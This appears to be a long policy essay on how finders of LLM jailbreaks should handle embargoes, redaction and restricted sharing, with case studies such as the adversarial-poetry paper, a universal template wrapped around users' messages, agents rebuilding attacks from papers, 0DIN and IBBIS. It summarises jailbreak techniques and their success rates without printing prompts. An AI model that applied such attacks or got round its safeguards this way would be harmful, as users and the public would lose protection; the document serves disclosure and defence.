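A longer extension is easier to justify when the prompt gives help with biological weapons, the method behind it still works, and skilled colleagues have failed to find a substitute. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, extending secrecy from 90 to 180 days raises the chance that someone else finds the prompt in that time from about 5% to 9%. At a rate of four rediscoveries a year, the chance rises from 63% to 86%, so the extra three months would probably protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

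The hardest case is a serious jailbreak with no fix expected soon. Anthropic treats the lack of a fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity rating, but this is also when a company will want the most time. PHP's maintainers let their repair stall for months when nobody had set a deadline. The finder can avoid a similar delay by granting extensions of a few weeks at a time, each in return for a step that reduces the danger immediately, such as sending risky requests to a weaker model.

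For an open-weight model, the finder should base the deadline on how long hosting companies need to install a classifier, because downloaded copies will be just as vulnerable when the deadline passes. After that, the finder still has reason to withhold the exact prompt for as long as those copies can give attackers dangerous help they can't easily get elsewhere.

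## Choosing what to publish

When the embargo ends, the finder has to decide what to include in the public report. The developers have had the exact prompt for weeks by then, so the report is mainly for everyone else. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know which models fail, and another researcher wants enough detail to check the claim, but attackers will read the report too.

### What each detail gives away

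| Detail | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | A reason to look for it and to press for a repair | Some confidence that a search will succeed |
| Which models fail | Customers can switch models or add their own filters | A list of easier targets |
| Success rates | A sense of urgency, and a baseline for testing a repair | An estimate of how many attempts they will need |
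| Family of technique | A direction for testing and training | A direction for their own search |
| Redacted examples | Evidence that the answers were harmful | Whatever the author forgot to remove |
| Prompt | An exact test, and material for training a classifier | A tool that works until the developer blocks it |
| Code | The means to repeat and extend the experiment | New prompts after the developer blocks the old ones |

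The order is only approximate, because details reveal more when combined. An attacker learns very little from a success rate averaged over ten models, but if the results are split by model and type of harm, the attacker can see which company's model to try first and what to ask it. An author can leave out the names and say that six of the ten models failed, but then customers can't protect themselves and the companies feel no pressure.

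Descriptions of the technique vary most in how much they reveal. 0DIN, the bug-bounty programme behind the JEF formula, summarises each jailbreak in a few sentences in its *Public Disclosures* and omits the full prompt. Some summaries name the exact pretext the attacker used, which is most of what a competent reader would need to reproduce the jailbreak. The summaries are less useful for judging danger, because several combine a severity of "low" with a top score of 100, and an outsider can't work out why without the prompt or the model's answers.

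### Precedents from 2023 and 2024

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and run them on laboratory equipment. The team withheld the full data, code and prompts on safety grounds, and promised to release them once the United States had regulated AI. Readers got sample experiments and a simpler version of the program. The journal's reviewers could use the system through a web application, so someone outside the team did check the claims.

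The researchers conceded that others could reproduce their results with publicly available tools for building agents, so withholding the code was a modest obstacle. They also made its release depend on action by Congress, which was awkward because they couldn't control whether or when that would happen. If they had set a fixed date instead, they would have had to reconsider whether to keep withholding the code.

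Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published almost everything from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, including code that automatically searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They argued that the method was straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team would have discovered it.

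The companies could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could produce more. Advance warning helped less than it does with a software flaw, because nobody had a complete fix to install. But publication gave defenders a standard attack for testing new defences, and researchers were still using the paper's collection of harmful requests, AdvBench, in 2026.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues withheld the prompt of their 2024 hacking agent at OpenAI's request, and readers then could not settle a dispute over its results. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) found that exploits for most of the 15 flaws in the test were already online, and the agent could search the web. Without transcripts, readers could not tell whether it had worked out the attacks or looked them up.

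Later studies confirm that such agents can exploit known flaws, but at lower rates than the 87% in the 2024 test. The system that Ullah and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, found that the best agent could exploit at most 13% of 40 critical flaws in web software. Both studies used different flaws and agents from the 2024 test, so neither is a true replication. A log of the web pages the 2024 agent visited would have done much to settle Rohlf's objection, and it could have left out the prompt.

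### The poems that nobody could read

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025) that models often answer harmful requests written as verse. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and tried them on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. When they had an AI model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%.

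The researchers withheld the poems and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. They published nearly everything else, including success rates for each model and each type of harm, the general structure the poems share, and an outline of the automated conversion. An attacker could learn from the tables that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems and that requests about hacking worked best.

The researchers' explanations for withholding the poems conflict. In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), they called the verses too dangerous to share but said that making them was "probably easier than one might think". Matteo Prandi described the poems as something "that almost everybody can do", according to Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. The Independent, citing an interview in the Guardian, reports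 that the researchers kept the poems secret because they are easy to replicate.

If almost anyone can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them protects very little. The idea makes the attack easy, and the researchers put it in their paper's title. They have also said that the idea extends well beyond poetry. Piercosma Bisconti told The Irish Times (*Fooling AI with poetry*, 2026) that nearly any change of style can work, and Federico Pierucci told DW (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025) that countless variations are possible.

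A better argument for withholding the poems is that they were ready to use. Someone without the skill or patience to write a poem could have copied one that the researchers had already shown to work on most models. The automatically converted poems succeeded less often than the handmade ones, but they were tested on different requests, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The conversion also used five of the withheld poems as style examples, which an outsider would not have.

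Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, disagreed with the decision. "They should release their data," he wrote in his post *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* on Schneier on Security, and he later added a link to a rebuttal of the paper. A reader of the post pointed to the critic David Gerard, who considers the paper marketing because most of its authors are connected to DEXAI, a company that sells AI ethics services. A commercial interest gives readers a good reason to want to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

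Readers can check the paper only for consistency, and it contradicts itself in places. Success rates for Anthropic's models are 45 to 55% in the text but 10 to 45% in the table. Verse multiplies success by up to three in the introduction but by up to 18 in the abstract, a figure that fits only one model. These errors make it harder to trust the results readers can't check, but they don't overturn the main finding, because the increase is large for most companies' models.

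The press coverage overstated what the experiment showed. Under the researchers' rules, an answer could count as unsafe because the model went along with a harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions. Nobody tested whether any answer would help a person build a nuclear weapon, although WIRED's headline suggests one would. Because the poems and most of the answers were secret, readers could not tell how much the headline exaggerated. Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression applies here because the secrecy itself became news.

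The researchers offered their data to the companies. At the time of Fanatical Futurist's *new research finds ai guardrails can be broken using poetry* (2026), only Anthropic had replied, saying that it was reviewing the study. The researchers were also planning a public contest, hoping that real poets would write better attacks. The contest would produce many new poems that work as attacks, and the poets might be less discreet with them than the researchers.

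### Barton-Cooper's redactions

Rich Barton-Cooper was more careful with the universal jailbreak he had found by accident. His public account, from 2026, gives success rates for 23 models and for each type of harm. He names the broad kinds of technique in his template and cites earlier papers on each, but removes the explanation of how he combined them. (AI safety institutes and affected companies can ask for the full version.)

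He also measured which parts of the template mattered by removing one at a time, then published the results with the six parts numbered instead of named. Removing the most important part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 49 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One part made no difference. The results show that models have different weaknesses, but neither attackers nor defenders can do much with them without knowing what the parts are. Timm and colleagues had the same kind of result but chose to chart how much each of their techniques adds and how well it carries over to other models, which gives developers clearer priorities and attackers a better place to start.

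Barton-Cooper gave several reasons for publishing. Every technique in the template was already public, and he had tried to warn the affected companies. Publishing would also bring the results to developers and members of the public whom he could not contact himself. FAR.AI had just published a similar amount of detail. But he worried that any detail might help an attacker, and that a ranking of vulnerable models would show attackers which ones to target. He remained unsure how much to disclose, and thought it a bad sign that an independent researcher had to decide this alone.

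His argument that the techniques were old is weaker than it sounds, because his main finding is that old techniques still work when combined. Knowing this would help an attacker who had given up on each one individually. But FAR.AI had already reported the same finding, so his account added little to what attackers could already read.

Barton-Cooper prints the opening lines of several redacted answers, with quantities and procedures removed, and gives their length and some of their headings. This shows that the models didn't refuse and wrote at great length. Readers can't tell whether the instructions were correct, because the redaction removes the details they would need to check. The biologist who read some of the full answers provided much better evidence on that point.

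He also disclosed that someone who controls a service built on a model could wrap the template around ordinary users' messages, so that the model gives them harmful advice. He demonstrated this on Gemini 2.5 Pro and withheld the wording. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, since a reader may not have thought of attacking users this way. People who buy AI services from small resellers also need to know about the attack, and they could not have learned about it from a report to Google.

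### Rebuilding an attack from its description

Redaction depends on a description being much harder to use than the prompt or the code, and AI agents have narrowed that difference. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks and tested each under conditions close to those in the original paper. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, although individual attacks did up to 16 points worse or 20 points better. A rebuild took 28 minutes on average and, in a sample of 12 attacks, used about 3.9 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

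For eight of the 30 attacks, the agents had only the paper. Those eight succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 90% in the original studies. Withholding code matters more when the attack needs elaborate software. In a separate test of five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they could also read the original code. The difference ranged from about 5 to almost 49 percentage points, depending on the attack.

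*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with less computation. Its system turned each paper into reusable instructions for an AI model, rather than writing a new program for each attack, and used about 33,000 tokens on average. Across six papers, the average success rate was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% in the originals. The averages match partly by luck, since one attack did 34 points worse than its paper reported and another did 37.5 points better.

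At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, running the *Jailbreak Foundry* agents would cost about $19 per attack. Wu and colleagues' instructions would cost 17 cents, plus about 35 cents for each new harmful request. If an author withholds only the code, somebody can therefore overcome that obstacle for about $20.

These results are weaker evidence about carefully redacted papers, because the *Jailbreak Foundry* agents could copy prompt templates word for word when a paper printed them. Many of the targets were also old models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that were easy to jailbreak.

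Wu and colleagues came closer to testing redaction when they gave their system only parts of a paper. They used nine papers and ran 180 tests with each kind of excerpt, all against GPT-4o:

| What the system had to read | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end | 60.6% |
| A structured summary of those excerpts | 53.9% |
| The most informative paragraph about the method | 42.8% |
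| The first suitable paragraph about the method | 35.0% |
| Only the opening part of the paper | 33.3% |
| A paragraph of background | 32.2% |

When given only the background paragraph, which wasn't meant to explain the attack, the system still succeeded almost a third of the time, presumably because it could invent its own attacks and GPT-4o was easy to attack. There was no test without any text from the paper, so this result serves as a rough baseline. The best single paragraph raised the success rate by about 11 points over that baseline, and excerpts from the whole paper raised it by about 28.

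With so few tests, gaps of a few points mean nothing, and the pattern might differ for a modern target. Still, the results suggest that the amount of explanation matters more than any one sentence. An author who deletes the prompt but keeps a full account of the method's steps and settings may still give away much of the attack, while a single general sentence about the method probably reveals little to a capable attacker.

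### After a prompt becomes public

Publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. People increasingly posted them on sites that collect prompts, where newcomers could find them easily, and the users of 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

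The failure of 30 public jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 suggests that some companies now react much faster. Jailbreak methods keep working longer than the exact wording of a prompt. Wu and colleagues applied 30 published methods to newer models, and the methods succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31% on GPT-5.5 and 11% on Claude Opus 4.8. An automated classifier judged the answers and did not check whether the information was correct. Many of the methods were only months old, so the figures don't measure how long a method keeps working.

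A model can resist most attacks and still be very vulnerable to one. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests, the 30 rebuilt attacks succeeded on average about 30% of the time on GPT-5.1, but six of them never worked and one worked 94% of the time. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the most resistant of the ten models, the attacks averaged 9%, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Even if models resist most similar methods, an author can't assume that a particular method is harmless to publish.

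The exact wording of a prompt and the method behind it need separate publication decisions. Once every affected company has blocked the prompt and retests show that variations of it no longer draw out the harmful capability, publishing the wording gives attackers little beyond the method. But the method may still work on a less protected model. If that model can give equally dangerous help, a fix by the best-defended company does not justify describing the method in full.

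### What withholding costs

Every omission makes a claim harder to check. The dispute over the 2024 hacking agent lasted because Rohlf and the agent's creators were arguing about transcripts that only the creators had. Withholding details also protects weak work, since careless researchers can give the same safety reasons as careful ones. An author can reduce this problem without helping attackers much by publishing more about the testing: the dates, the exact versions of the models, the number of attempts, the rules for counting a success and the error rate of the graders.

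An author can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld prompt, which is a short code calculated from its text. Nobody can realistically work out a long prompt from its hash, but anyone who later receives the prompt can confirm that the author hasn't changed it. The hash doesn't prove that the prompt works, but it does stop an author from quietly replacing a failed prompt with a better one after somebody asks to test it.

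Withholding prompts also weakens defences. Developers who receive a private report can train their classifiers on a real example, but university researchers and small companies usually don't have one. The comparison that revealed GPT-5.1's uneven resistance was possible only because the attacks' inventors had published enough detail for others to rebuild them.

Publicity causes a different kind of harm when nobody can test the danger. Readers may fear a minor flaw too much, or decide after several such stories that all warnings about jailbreaks are advertising. A dull title and a modest press release would avoid much of this, but they are rare, probably because they would bring the researchers less attention.

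Despite these drawbacks, withholding a prompt keeps it from people who could copy it but could not write a substitute. That group is large today, though it shrinks as AI agents get better at rebuilding attacks from descriptions. The benefit is greatest for a finished, reliable prompt that still works and helps with something catastrophic. It is close to zero for a prompt that every developer has blocked, or that its author says anybody could write in ten minutes.

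### A checklist before publication

An author or reviewer should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the report state what is missing and why, and give a date for reconsidering?
2. Has every affected developer had the exact prompt and time to act, and has the author retested the models since?
3. Could a reader judge the experiment from the model versions, dates, number of attempts and grading rules?
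4. Has somebody outside the team run the full prompt, and does the report name them?
5. Has a colleague who never saw the prompt tried to rebuild it from the draft, with an AI agent's help, and failed to do so quickly?
6. Has the author checked the appendices, screenshots, figure labels and code repository for the details removed from the main text?
7. Do the title and press release claim only what the tests measured?

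If a draft fails the fifth test but the colleague gets an equally good prompt just as quickly without it, the redactions aren't protecting anyone, and the author can put the detail back instead of cutting more.

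## Sharing the full prompt with selected recipients

Anyone who wants to check a redacted report has to get the prompt from its author, as does a company that suspects its own model is affected. Under restricted distribution, whoever holds the prompt has to decide who may see it and how to stop them from passing it on.

Universities and health registries have long shared sensitive records with selected recipients, so a finder can borrow their rules. But those rules mostly protect large files that take skill to use. A prompt may be only 150 words long, and anyone who has read it can retype it or write another that has the same effect.

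### Choosing the recipients

In *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023) describe seven tiers of access, with more requirements at each step. They consider it too crude to offer only a free download or a formal application, as holders of research data used to do.

Rank matters a good deal in the stricter schemes. FaceBase, a US repository of data on how faces develop, accepts requests for its controlled data only from permanent staff at professor or senior researcher level. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply, but a senior colleague can name them on a request. That colleague is responsible for everyone named and could lose their job if one of them misuses the data.

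A rule like that would exclude many of the people who are best at jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper was on a temporary research programme when he found his template, so he might not have qualified to receive it from somebody else. Seniority is also a poor guide to whether a person can handle a prompt properly, since using one takes no training.

A better criterion is whether the recipient needs the full prompt. A company whose model is affected needs it to build a defence. A hospital choosing a chatbot only needs to know whether the prompt works on that chatbot, and the prompt's holder can run the test and send back the result.

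The holder can reduce the risk of a leak by leaving out any recipient who isn't needed. If, for illustration, each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five recipients, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. Each person who receives the prompt counts as a recipient, so a company that circulates it to 50 engineers counts as 50.

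The holder also has to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be, for instance by replying to an address listed on the organisation's website. This takes time, and a committee that meets once a month might not approve a request until after the embargo has ended. It is therefore better to share prompts with a list of recipients vetted in advance, as Linux distributions do with their private mailing lists.

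### What recipients sign

Data agreements typically cover storage and breaches. BNR's *Research Data Sharing Agreement*, from a health registry in Barbados, requires researchers to store data on encrypted institutional systems, not on personal laptops, and to report any suspected breach or misuse immediately. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, a template for open-source software projects, requires anyone who accidentally discloses information to tell the project what leaked and to whom. People who break the policy are removed from the list of recipients.

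Removal from the list of recipients hurts a software maker because the company will miss the next warning. It doesn't hurt a researcher who asked for one prompt and has already read it, so the holder of the prompt needs another penalty, such as one set in a contract with the researcher's employer.

An agreement that protects only a prompt's exact wording is nearly useless, since a recipient could reword every sentence and share the result. FaceBase's rules address a similar problem by defining "data derivatives" separately from the original data. The equivalent for a prompt would be any text written while consulting the original.

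The people with the best reasons to see a jailbreak often write jailbreaks themselves, using the same public techniques. A broad confidentiality clause could stop them from publishing their own work or leave them unable to prove that it was theirs. To avoid this, recipients can deposit cryptographic hashes of their existing prompts before they open the new one, so that they can later show which ideas came first.

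### Where the prompt is kept

Some archives never let data leave their systems. SOMAR, a University of Michigan archive of social-media data, keeps its most sensitive collections in a virtual data enclave, a secure online workspace. Researchers must study the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election data there. An enclave is a good way to stop someone from taking millions of records, but it protects a prompt less well because a person can photograph the screen or remember the text.

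A prompt allows a stronger version of the enclave, in which the recipient never sees the text. The recipient can still check a claimed success rate by submitting questions. The system inserts each question into the prompt, sends the combined text to the model, and returns the answer or just a grade.

The holder would have to limit the recipient's questions to an agreed set. Otherwise the recipient could get dangerous help without having the prompt. The system would also need to screen the answers, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions.

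A recipient who tests the prompt on a hosted model also discloses it to the company hosting the model, which may keep a record of it. This is harmless if the company already has the prompt, but the recipient might try another company's model or go through a small reseller. The agreement should list the services on which the recipient may run the prompt. The recipient can test open-weight models on a computer with no internet connection.

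### Tracing a leak

The holder can give each recipient a slightly different copy. If either of two wordings will do in ten places in the prompt, the holder can make 1,024 (2¹⁰) distinct copies. When one turns up on a forum, its wording identifies the recipient. Luigi Auriemma's data packet exposed the 2012 leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme in much the same way.

The holder has to test every marked version, because small changes can make a jailbreak fail. Two recipients who compare copies will notice the differences, and a language model can remove the marks in seconds by rewriting the text. Marking a prompt is therefore more likely to catch a careless recipient than a malicious one.

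A leaked prompt can be easier to detect than most leaked secrets because attackers have to send it to a model to use it. A developer can search its own traffic for the marked wording and may notice a leak before anyone posts the prompt publicly. This doesn't work when attackers run private copies of open-weight models.

If a long passage in a circulating prompt matches one marked copy word for word, that is strong evidence of a leak. A similar approach alone is almost no evidence. Many people wrongly blamed a leak for the Dirty Frag exploit, and the same mistake is even easier to make with jailbreaks, because the people who write them combine the same few dozen techniques.

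### Ending access

The holder can close an account and ask recipients to confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies. This doesn't erase what people remember, but it removes forgotten copies in old emails and shared folders, which are probably the most likely to leak.

Access should end on a fixed date, or earlier if the recipient finishes the stated work or changes jobs. A recipient who still needs the prompt can apply again. Somebody also has to take over if the finder moves on, and an independent researcher who keeps the only full copy on a laptop has not arranged for this.

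### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt at restricted distribution failed before anything was distributed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

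That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board could only advise. The US government was meanwhile supposed to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

No workable system appeared, and flu experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough. Such a system would have needed an organisation to hold the details and agreed rules for judging applicants from many countries, including laboratories that wanted to look for the dangerous mutations in wild birds. Fouchier had also described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so he had already disclosed part of what was to be restricted.

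In March the board considered revised manuscripts, which explained, among other things, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

A redacted paper that offers "details on request" needs a steward, someone ready to answer the requests. If nobody has that job when the paper is due, the finder must either publish the full prompt or publish nothing. The finder should therefore arrange for a steward before the embargo ends rather than wait for a journal to ask for one.

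The comparison with the flu research is less useful for judging how many people need access. Hundreds of laboratories had some claim to the flu data, but only a few companies can repair the leading models, so a prompt is easier to share selectively. A prompt is also easier to misuse, because repeating the flu work took a high-security laboratory and years of training.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, its text generator, on 14 February 2019 and released only the smallest of four versions. It held back the training data and training code as well as the larger models. The rest came out in steps:

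| Date in 2019 | Released to everyone | Still held back from the public |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | The two largest, which OpenAI offered to selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | The largest |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | No version of the model |

The partners included four universities, which studied whether people could detect the model's writing and whether extremists could use it for propaganda. OpenAI also published a standard legal agreement for sharing models in this way.

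By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, and none of them had publicly released a version as large as the full model. Two days after the August release, the two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI still held back its largest version for another ten weeks. In November it explained that it had wanted to complete the staged release as a test case and had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

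The restriction depended on every group that rebuilt the model keeping quiet, and it ended when one of them went public. Substitutes for a prompt can be far easier to produce than a rebuilt model, so the holder of a prompt would need the cooperation of people who don't know there is a secret.

The absence of misuse is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared and could have been harmless even without the delay.

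Someone who finds a jailbreak can't exactly copy OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI could release a weaker model first and watch what people did with it, but a jailbreak seldom has a weaker version. Although the finder can share the results before the technique, the first release of the working prompt gives away nearly everything.

### The toxin data held by IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for sequences that could produce something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite toxins such as ricin so that the screening software missed them. The altered versions existed only on computers. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, the team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test and repair the software.

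Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with these and other partners, modelled on coordinated disclosure in computer security. The researchers delayed publication until the screening companies had widely adopted the fixes.

They then faced the problem that the flu advisers had failed to solve. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected their first manuscript because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because they had meant to prevent bad actors from reproducing it.

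The solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the software itself. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and is suited to the material they receive.

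IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme doesn't depend on grant renewals. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This is the best model a finder has, mainly because the people who hold the material don't have reputations that depend on it. A sceptical reader can ask IBBIS for the data without persuading the authors. The tiers would also work for prompts. A university group could receive full test results and a description of the method, while only affected developers and a few independent testers would receive the prompt.

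The journal's approval shows that editors will accept the scheme, but not that recipients will keep the data from leaking. A leak would also have been less dangerous by the time IBBIS took over, because most of the screening companies had installed the repairs. Someone who obtained the toxin data would still have to order the DNA, make the protein and find a way to use it.

The scheme also makes sense only if the material will matter for years. A prompt for a hosted model may be obsolete within a month, and few finders could fund an endowment. IBBIS's arrangement would suit a single prompt less well than a standing collection of jailbreaks from many finders, with one set of reviewers and one list of approved recipients.

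*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a January 2026 proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to tier access to biological AI tools according to the risk each tool poses. If only vetted users can reach a model's dangerous abilities, a leaked prompt is less useful to everyone else.

### FAR.AI's report on request

The public version of the study behind FAR.AI's security leaderboard redacts some information about the successful jailbreaks. Before publishing it, Timm and colleagues sent the unredacted version to leading AI companies so that the companies could correct factual errors and improve their defences. The researchers shared the full transcripts of harmful answers only with the companies whose models had produced them.

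Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and "established security researchers" can still request the unredacted report by filling in a form with their name, organisation and intended use. IBBIS asks for the same three things. FAR.AI's public description includes no outside committee, tiers, agreement or end date, though it may well have some of these in practice. The description also doesn't define "established", and FAR.AI presumably decides which researchers qualify.

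The arrangement is quick and requires few resources, which suits material that goes out of date. Its weakness is that the methods behind the prompts keep working longer than the exact wording, so a leaked report could still help attackers after every prompt in it had stopped working.

Barton-Cooper's narrower list leaves out independent researchers, so a university researcher who doubts his results has to rely on a safety institute or an affected company to check them.

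### 0DIN's paid early access

Mozilla's 0DIN shares unpublished jailbreaks with paying customers. An August 2026 copy of its disclosure page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones (89% of the total), and offered customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports.

0DIN's subscription service, the Threat Feed, is meant for companies that use AI models and want to defend their own systems. Free users get a dashboard, basic facts about each report and packs of automated tests. Paid plans add the prompts, the models' answers and bulk export. Subscribers have to use multi-factor authentication, and administrators can limit what each group of users sees. These controls protect the account but not the files that a subscriber has exported.

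People who find jailbreaks for 0DIN are under tighter rules than 0DIN itself, which sells them. 0DIN's terms, last updated in October 2026, require finders to keep a submission confidential during a two-week validation period. Finders who accept a contract must then stay silent until 0DIN publishes. 0DIN normally pays up to $5,000 for a jailbreak, depending on severity.

0DIN publishes a model's flaw once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, and it sets no deadline for doing so. For flaws in applications built on models, it gives a vendor it has reached at most 120 days.

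0DIN has a conflict of interest. Customers pay partly for access to unpublished reports, and each report loses that value when 0DIN publishes it. 0DIN also decides how long each report stays secret, and the finder has sold the right to object. Nothing in the terms suggests that 0DIN has delayed a report for money. But a cautious non-commercial holder might keep the same prompts secret just as long, so an outsider cannot tell whether 0DIN is withholding a report out of caution or for profit.

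0DIN's terms don't guarantee that the affected vendor, which can repair the model, gets a jailbreak prompt before the feed's subscribers do. Figueroa (2025), in *ODIN Product Launch*, promised that a newly validated jailbreak would reach the feed "within hours". 0DIN tries to contact the vendor after 0DIN has a contract with the finder. It sends an overview first, and the vendor then has to opt in to get the full report.

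Sellers of software flaws have gone much further. Under its *2021 Disclosure Policy* (2021), Exodus Intelligence told paying subscribers about unpatched flaws six months before it told the vendor. It acknowledged the value to customers of a long "0-day shelf life", the time before a flaw becomes known and loses its value. 0DIN at least aims to warn vendors early.

There is a decent case for 0DIN's subscription model, because the subscribers include companies that no developer would think to warn, and the feed gives them rules for detecting each attack. Their fees can also help fund bounties for jailbreaks that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't reward. Most of the conflict would disappear if 0DIN sent vendors the full prompt first, set a maximum period of secrecy, and let someone with no share in the revenue decide on extensions.

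### Export rules and the published exception

A non-disclosure agreement binds only the people who signed it. To keep a prompt from spreading beyond them, the holder would need help from the government, and American law offers little such help.

US export rules cover information as well as goods, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But the rules don't apply to published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, defines this as unclassified technology or software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A post on an open website qualifies, as does a manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it.

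This favours the least cautious choice. The rules don't apply to a researcher who posts a prompt publicly, but one who emails it to five chosen foreign colleagues under a non-disclosure agreement can't use the exception, because the agreement restricts further sharing. Nor can an author who sends reviewers a prompt that the printed paper will leave out. Anyone who had set up selective access to the flu papers would have faced the same difficulty.

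A researcher who loses the exception needs a licence only if the rules control the material. A prompt on its own usually won't be controlled, since it contains instructions for a chatbot and not for building a weapon. The model's answers are a bigger risk. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, leading models can likely already produce export-controlled technical information. A finder who shares a jailbreak abroad should therefore send the prompt without the harmful answers, unless a lawyer has reviewed them. The Wassenaar exemptions for vulnerability disclosure may help with hacking, but they weren't written for weapons chemistry.

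The government can narrow the exception, as it already has for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Those files remain controlled even when they are on the internet. A ready-to-use prompt is a little like such a file, but the August text had no similar clause for prompts.

Other countries may restrict authors more. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised flu paper to *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a licence could be required.

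### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controlled the models but didn't stop anyone from sharing the technique in Amazon's report, so it isn't a precedent for controlling jailbreaks.

Commerce sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters often come before a public rule, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they are normally private. Bloomberg published this one four days after it arrived.

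Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

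Lawyers mainly dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally isn't an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, technology is released only when something reveals it, and a Fable user never sees the model's parameters or code.

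Commerce could reply that a rival might use the model's answers to train a copy of it. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

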